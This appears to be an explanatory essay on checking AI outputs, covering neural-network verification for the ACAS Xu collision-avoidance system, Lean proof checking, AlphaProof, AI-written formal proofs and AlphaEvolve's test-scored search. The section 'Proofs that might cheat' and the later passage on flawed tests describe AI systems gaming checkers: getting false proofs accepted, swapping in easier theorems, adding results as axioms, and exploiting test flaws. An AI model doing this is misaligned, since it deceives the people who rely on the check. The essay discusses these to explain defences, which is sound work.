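The analysis worked backward from near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and at the same altitude. It divided all such collisions into 1.27 million groups by position, speed, heading and recent advice. For each group, a program calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and ran the networks to see whether they would have given the advice that led to the collision. If so, the program went back another second. If this process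 reached a point where the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range, the system could steer a normal encounter into a collision.

The program rounded each situation to a grid before running the networks, to keep the number of situations finite. It found collisions within about a minute, and Bak and Tran confirmed them by replaying the encounters without rounding.

In one case, a fast intruder approaches a slow aircraft from behind. The aircraft is already moving out of the intruder's path, but the system turns it back into that path and causes a collision. A low collision rate in simulation can hide such cases, because the system may prevent many more collisions than it causes. In another case, the advice switches from "weak left" to "strong right" seconds before a collision, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumps from −180° to 180°. This is a large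 change in the network's input, although the aircraft have barely moved.

Random testing is a poor way to find these faults. When the intruder stayed at the same altitude, a batch of 1.5 million simulated encounters produced about 17 collisions on average. Across 100 such batches, the avoiding aircraft flew no faster than 452 feet per second in any collision, while the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second.

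Bak and Tran proved safety when the avoiding aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. That proof took 32 minutes, but it applies only to a version of the system that rounds its inputs to the grid. At 964 feet per second, the original system could still cause a collision.

They tested the networks but not the table of computed advice that the networks imitate, so some of these faults may come from the table. A slow aircraft also can't always escape a fast one, whatever advice it gets. But the tail-chase case is hard to excuse, because the aircraft would have been safer ignoring the system.

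### Rounding errors

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as true is true. Most proofs about networks treat the calculations as exact, but computers round numbers, so the result can depend on the order of operations, as *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) explains. In double precision, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. An aircraft's computer may add the numbers in a different order from the solver that verified the network.

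*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that rounding error can matter in practice by finding inputs that violated guarantees from a verifier that ignored it. Reluplex has the same weakness. It regularly measures its accumulated error and corrects it if necessary, but Katz and colleagues say that this does not guarantee soundness. Bak and Tran's method largely avoids the problem because it runs the network on every grid point instead of reasoning about the network's arithmetic.

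When one tool proves a property and another reports a counterexample, the competition's organisers run the network on the counterexample in a fixed software environment. The counterexample overturns the proof only if it breaks the property exactly. This makes the ruling repeatable, but the organisers' run also involves rounding, so a very close case could come out differently on another computer.

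Verifiers can also have ordinary bugs. In the main part of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, had one such result. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers had built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. The organisers want tools to eventually output proofs that a separate checker could confirm.

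### What verifiers can handle now

α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition. Like most of the best tools, it first calculates rough limits on a network's output and splits the problem into cases only if the limits are too loose, as they were in the two-unit example.

The largest network, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the properties tested on it. But each property covers slightly altered versions of a single photograph, whereas some ACAS Xu properties cover nearly every situation the system could meet. A large network is much easier to verify over a small range of inputs.

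The type of network matters too. The competition included two vision transformers with only two or three layers and fewer than 77,000 parameters. GPT-3, also a transformer, is more than two million times larger. α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of 200 properties of these small networks within 100 seconds each. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but the test would rarely catch a wrongly reported proof because its designers had removed most of the false properties.

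Tools can verify some safety properties of whole control systems if the systems are small. In one set of 12 problems, each problem combines a neural network controller with a model of how the controlled system moves, and the task is to determine whether the system stays within safe limits from every starting point. Three tools solved all 12, but the networks have at most about 4,000 parameters and six inputs.

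### Choosing what to prove

It is easy to state formally that the network never advises a left turn in a given region. The region is a range for each input, and the property holds if a left turn never has the best score within it. Stating that the system avoids collisions is harder, because it requires a definition of a collision, a model of how aircraft move and assumptions about the intruder.

Even a simple property can be the wrong one to verify. Katz and colleagues expected that "clear of conflict" would never be the worst option when the intruder was distant and slow. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks for which it reached a result. The team then judged this behaviour acceptable, because the networks are biased towards repeating their previous advice.

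Boniol and colleagues found that several of the ten properties fail on the original tables. For instance, the rule against strong turns at large vertical separation fails if the previous advice was a weak turn. Katz and colleagues had written that property for a single network, where the previous advice was "clear of conflict", and it holds in the matching table. Where it fails, engineers have to decide whether the table or the property is wrong.

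Language makes this harder still. Another set of problems in the competition concerns small networks that classify sentences, for example to recognise when someone is asking a chatbot whether it is human. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The property to be proved is that the network gives the right answer for every list inside a box drawn around the lists for some paraphrases of the sentence. Two tools settled all 1,080 of these problems and showed that the property holds in 418 of them. But a new paraphrase could fall outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

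Engineers have no comparable way to state that a network "reasons correctly". They could require it to give the same answers as a trusted reference, but that assumes somebody already has the right answers. Such a requirement would also not test the reasoning, since the Clock and Pizza networks would both meet it despite computing their answers differently.

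## Proofs and programs: learned search with output that can be checked

Engineers have no formal way to state that a network reasons correctly, but for some tasks they don't need one. They can let a learned system search for an answer by any method, then have a much simpler procedure, written by people, accept or reject what it finds. The ACAS Xu networks needed proofs in advance because an aircraft can't wait for someone to check each piece of advice. A mathematical proof can be checked after the system finds it, and only that one proof has to be right.

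Learned search with checkable output works well when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. For example, it takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone given 83 and 97 can confirm them in a few seconds without knowing where they came from.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical arguments written in a formal language. Leo de Moura introduced it in 2013. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls the problem Lean addresses a "trust bottleneck", because no researcher can personally verify every result they rely on.

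Abramov (2025), in *The Math Is Haunted*, introduces Lean with a theorem that takes two lines:

```
theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by
  rfl
```

The first line names the theorem and states it. The second is the proof, in which `rfl` applies the rule that everything equals itself. If the statement were 2 = 3, Lean would reject this proof. A user can also mark a gap by writing `sorry` in place of a proof. Lean then treats the goal as proved, but a theorem that relies on `sorry` has no proof.

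In longer proofs, the user applies a series of tactics, small programs that each change what remains to be proved. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example `let p := minFac (n! + 1)`, the main step in a proof that there is always a prime number greater than n. Here n! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n, and p is the smallest factor of n! + 1 greater than 1, so p is prime. The numbers from 2 to n all divide n! exactly, so dividing n! + 1 by any of them leaves a remainder of 1. Therefore p must be greater than n. Thinking of n! + 1 takes some ingenuity, but the remaining steps are routine.

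The tactics produce a proof term, a complete record of the argument from the axioms to the conclusion. A part of Lean called the kernel then checks this record. The kernel examines only the finished proof, so the check is the same whether a mathematician or a neural network chose the tactics.

People have also built mathlib, a library of checked results, so a new proof can cite an old theorem without proving it again. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, puts the library at nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines of code.

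### AlphaProof

DeepMind's AlphaProof treats proving a theorem much as AlphaZero treats a game of chess. The position is the list of remaining goals, and a move is a tactic. A 3-billion-parameter network suggests tactics and estimates how hard the goals are, and a tree search uses both to decide what to try next. If a goal splits into several parts, the search must prove all of them, but it needs only one successful tactic for each.

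AlphaProof receives a reward of −1 for each tactic, so training favors short proofs. When a goal splits into parts, only the longest branch counts toward the return. If one part takes three more tactics and the other takes ten, the return from that point is −10, not −13.

Hubert and colleagues first trained the network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on 300,000 examples of steps from human proofs in mathlib. The next stage, reinforcement learning, needed a huge supply of problems. Every game of chess begins from the same position, but a system that always began from the same theorem would learn very little. The team therefore used a language model to translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements.

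A translation might not mean the same as the original problem, but this did little harm in training. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement as written, and Lean's check of a proof was just as useful when the statement wasn't the intended one. The test statements had to match the original problems, so people wrote them in Lean by hand.

AlphaProof's main training took about 80,000 TPU days, equivalent to 4,000 of Google's AI processors running for 20 days. This training greatly reduced how much search the system needed. The final version solved about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems with 300 steps of search, a rate that earlier versions could not reach even with far more steps.

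While attempting the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generates many variants of each one, such as simpler or more general versions, and trains on them. On two sets of competition problems, increasing the search from 2 TPU minutes to 12 TPU hours per problem raised the share solved by more than 10 percentage points. Training on variants added another 15 points but could take hundreds of TPU days per problem.

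At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the contest. According to Google DeepMind (2024), AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, together solved four of the six problems, equivalent to a silver medal. AlphaProof's computation took days, far longer than human contestants have, so the result is better evidence of what it can prove given enough time than of how it compares with a good student.

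Nobody needed to understand AlphaProof's network to accept its proofs, because the proofs could be checked. The network can make errors as serious as those of KataGo's network, but at worst AlphaProof fails to find a proof.

### Proofs in ordinary language

In July 2025, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI scored 35 of 42 points at the IMO, reaching gold-medal level. Four perfect solutions, as in 2024, are worth 28. Asher (2025), writing in the Lean community's chat forum, noted that the model used no tools, including Lean, and took about as long as the students. It wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical English.

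This is some evidence for Sutton's view, because a general model outscored a system built around formal proof. But the models were a year apart, and using Lean doesn't seem to have kept other systems from scoring well. *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* lists a gold medal at the same IMO for Harmonic's Aristotle, which uses Lean, and a silver for ByteDance's Seed Prover.

The bigger difference is who checks the proofs. Experts have to read a proof written in ordinary language, and they can miss a false step if the writing is fluent. This is manageable at an Olympiad, which has six problems with established answers, but much harder in research. When OpenAI later submitted proofs for First Proof, a set of research problems, it used human judgment to choose the best of a few attempts at some of them. People could not do that for hundreds of attempts at hundreds of problems.

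In 2026 it became practical to have both kinds of proof. A model can find an argument in ordinary language, and a model can then translate it into Lean, a step researchers call autoformalization. Hales led an earlier effort to formalize a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. That formalization took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced an AI-written formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It took 11 days and came to 13 million lines, about five times the length of mathlib.

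A proof's length is a poor measure of achievement, though. Pruning cut an AI-written proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions from about 500,000 lines to about 200,000.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. TechSpot reports in *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) that they contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 of the about 4,000 problems the company had given the model. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI estimates in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The model worked without an elaborate harness, and many of the results were not formally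 checked.

About 45% of the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released came with Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code, according to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics.

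The withdrawals are very weak evidence that the papers with Lean code are more reliable. All three came from one mistake, and more than half of the manuscripts had no code, so a mistake in a randomly chosen paper would probably have been in one without code anyway.

A much better reason to trust a formal proof is that the kernel checks every step. A sign error usually leaves a line that doesn't follow from the one before, and the kernel would reject it. One of the two dependent papers could still have passed if its Lean code had included the faulty result as an assumption. The formal theorem would then have been true, but it would have shown only that the conclusion holds if the assumption does.

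OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Retraction Watch reports that the changes included repaired proofs, corrected statements and clearer assumptions. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, was not surprised that one error had spread to three papers and suspects that people will find more.

### Whether the theorem is the intended one

Lean can show that a statement has a proof, but it can't show that the statement means what its author intended. The Xena Project illustrates this with an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more:

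```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In words, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as a statement.

Anyone who tried to prove the theorem would notice this mistake, because no proof exists. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone writes a theorem about every whole number that is greater than 5 and less than 3. There are no such numbers, so the theorem is true whatever it says about them, and Lean will accept a proof of it.

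A mathematician who knows Lean can usually spot these mistakes in a short statement. But some statements are very long because mathlib does not yet contain all the concepts they use. Stating the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines on top of mathlib.

The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and the Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. According to the post, the proof itself is by far the strongest evidence that the definitions are right. This makes sense because the theorem claims to list every finite simple group, so a mistake in the definition of one group would probably leave a gap in the list and make the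 theorem false.

The formal statement can also cover less than the paper claims. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main result. For example, one manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960. Its headline Lean theorem is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which is impressive according to the Xena post but is not the full conjecture. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main results, but someone who read only "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed it did.

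A person therefore still has to compare the two statements. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes Axiom's usual method, in which its model translates a problem into Lean and proves it, and a separate checker verifies each step of the proof. The checker does not verify the translation. The kernel has checked the proofs in Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-formalized research, but the collection warns that people need to verify that the statements match the originals.

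### Proofs that might cheat

An AI system may also exploit faults in the checker. Training that rewards a model for every accepted proof also rewards it for getting a false one accepted. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead, and puts all unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the second group.

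The manual recommends a tool called Comparator for such proofs. People write a challenge file that states the theorem and leaves the proof as `sorry`, and the AI system has to supply a second file that contains the proof. Comparator then checks the second file against the first, so the system can't swap in an easier theorem.

A reader should also check which axioms a proof uses, because anyone can prove a theorem by adding it as an axiom. Lean's kernel had a soundness bug in 2026, meaning a fault that could let it accept a false statement. Running the proof through a second kernel written by other people helps guard against such bugs, because the two kernels are unlikely to share the same fault.

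The website Artificial Wasteland examined these questions for the 26 Lean files behind its own pages. *The Footprint Moved* reports that six kernels accepted all 26, but two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and thirteen statements on the site claimed more than the files proved. This is a tiny sample from one site, but it suggests that the kernel is much less likely to be wrong than someone's description of what it checked.

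### Whether anyone understands the proof

A verified proof can be as hard to read as a neural network. Every line of Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem can be inspected, but at 13 million lines it is too long for anyone to realistically read in full. When Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to look at it, the proof quickly used up the computer's memory. The author could compile it only after Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

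How much this matters depends on why someone wants the proof. Langley (2026) argues in *We have proof automation now* that once the statement is correct, in theory only the existence of a proof matters, not its contents. That is mostly right for someone checking whether software is safe. Mathematicians often want more, because a good proof can show why a theorem is true and provide methods for later problems.

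So far, people have supplied much of that explanation afterwards. Mathematicians at Axiom write an account to go with each formal proof. OpenAI published ten summaries of its model's reasoning with the 722 manuscripts and plans to fund workshops to help people understand the major results. Ten summaries are few for 372 problems, and a model's summary may not accurately describe how it found the proof.

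In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) responded to OpenAI's release. All seven are experts in formal proof, and they are optimistic about what AI can contribute. But they think trying to formalize everything as quickly as possible would waste resources at best and more likely do lasting damage.

### From proofs to programs

Lean can also check proofs about software, for example that a program never reads outside its own memory. Such proofs used to take too much work for most projects. Langley cites seL4, an operating-system kernel whose engineers spent about ten times as long proving it correct as designing and writing it, and wrote more than 20 lines of proof for every line of code. AI-written proofs could make such proofs practical for far more software, although someone would still have to state correctly what the program should do.

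Most programs have no such proof, and the usual substitute is a test that scores each one. DeepMind built FunSearch, published in 2024, and its successor AlphaEvolve around such tests. A language model writes variations on existing programs, an evaluator runs and scores them, and the model then varies those that score well.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes AlphaEvolve's loop in more detail. A person provides instructions, an initial program and the evaluator. AlphaEvolve then picks earlier programs from its database and uses language models to change them. It compiles and scores the new versions, and adds only the best correct ones to the database.

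If AlphaEvolve kept only the highest-scoring programs, it could end up with many copies of one idea, so it also keeps programs that differ in other ways. One method divides programs into groups, for instance by length, and saves the best in each group. This can preserve a long program that scores badly now but may contain an idea useful in a later version. Another method develops several populations separately so that they can evolve in different directions.

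FunSearch changed a single function within a human-written template, whereas AlphaEvolve can change whole programs. Sequoia Capital's *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution*, based on an interview with one of DeepMind's research leaders, attributes much of AlphaEvolve's success to removing the templates. The same trend appears in programming contests, where o3 did without the procedure that people had built for o1-ioi.

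People still design the loop and the evaluator, and the evaluator can take a lot of work. The experts studied in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months finding the constraints and scoring that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They often noticed what they had left out only after seeing the first results.

### The rule for Google's data centres

AlphaEvolve's best-known practical result is a rule for Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Assigning jobs is difficult because a machine can run out of one resource while it still has plenty of another, leaving what VentureBeat calls "stranded resources".

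Suppose a job needs 4 processor cores and 16 GB of memory, and two machines have room for it. The first has 8 cores and 17 GB free, so the job would leave it with 4 cores but only 1 GB of memory, and those cores would probably sit idle. The second has 8 cores and 32 GB free, so it would still have room for another job of the same size. Choosing between two machines is easy, but it is much harder to find a rule that works well across a huge number of machines and jobs with widely different requirements.

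AlphaEvolve found what Google DeepMind (2025) calls a simple heuristic. By May 2025, the heuristic had been in use for over a year, and it recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. In a fleet of a million machines, that would be equivalent to 7,000 machines.

In its 2025 paper, the AlphaEvolve team says it chose the rule over a neural network trained by deep reinforcement learning to place the jobs, partly because the rule performed better. The paper doesn't report how much better, so this is weak evidence about which method is more accurate in general. But it does show that Google did not lose performance by choosing the readable option in this case, as Rudin would have hoped.

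The team's other reasons were the practical advantages of human-readable code, which DeepMind lists as interpretability, debuggability, predictability and ease of deployment. If Borg starts assigning jobs to unexpected machines, an engineer can read the rule, work out what it does with an unusual job and change a line. If the rule were a neural network, the engineer would have to retrain it, and retraining gave KataGo's developer only a partial fix.

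People can read the scheduling rule, but nobody has proved that it is the best one or that it will keep working well. The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is far too long for people to read, but the kernel has verified it. In both cases a learned system did the search, which remains opaque.

### Why a test score is weaker than a proof

A test covers only the cases that someone included. A scheduling rule that does well on past workloads may do worse when Google's customers start running different jobs. The damage would be limited, because the worst likely outcome is wasted capacity and Google can measure the rule's savings while it is in use. A good average score was much less reassuring for ACAS Xu, because its failures would be rare and fatal.

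A flawed test also does more harm the more a system searches. Let p be the share of candidate programs that are correct, and let e be the share of incorrect ones that pass the test anyway. If every correct program passes, then the share of accepted programs that are wrong is

(1 − p)e / [p + (1 − p)e].

If half the candidate programs are correct and the test accepts 1% of the wrong ones, about 1% of the accepted programs are wrong. If only one candidate in a thousand is correct, the same test gives a set of accepted programs of which about 91% are wrong. AlphaEvolve may do worse than this because it builds on high-scoring programs, so a program that exploits a flaw in the test will lead to more programs that do the same. A sound proof checker accepts no invalid proofs, so the system can search indefinitely without accepting one.

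*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes using AlphaEvolve to find new mathematical constructions. A program can often check a construction exactly, which makes its score as reliable as a proof. Suppose the task is to place as many points as possible on a grid with no three in a straight line. A program can check every set of three points, and if none lie on a line, this proves the arrangement is valid. But the check doesn't show that a larger arrangement is impossible, which would require a different kind of proof.

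### Which tasks have a usable check

Learned search with checked output works best when people can state exactly what they want and a computer can quickly check whether a result satisfies it. Formally stated mathematical problems meet this standard, as do many puzzles and constructions. Software meets it if someone has written a precise specification.

Many other tasks have useful but incomplete checks, such as the hidden tests for contest programs or the boards on which GPT-6 Astra tested its own solvers for ARC-AGI-3. AlphaEvolve requires at least this kind of check. Its users must supply an automatic way to evaluate solutions, and the solutions must take the form of algorithms (AIwire, 2025).

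Much of what people ask AI systems to do cannot be adequately checked. No program can determine whether a legal argument is fair, whether an essay is worth reading or whether a new drug will be safe in twenty years. Microsoft could score MAI-DxO because its simulated cases came with known diagnoses, but a doctor with a new patient has no known diagnosis to check the system's answer against.

Sometimes people can check part of such a task. A hospital's software can reject any treatment plan that exceeds the maximum dose of a drug, whether a doctor or an AI system wrote it. The software can't confirm that the plan is right for the patient, so the hospital still has to rely on the doctor's judgment, the AI system's record on earlier patients, or both.
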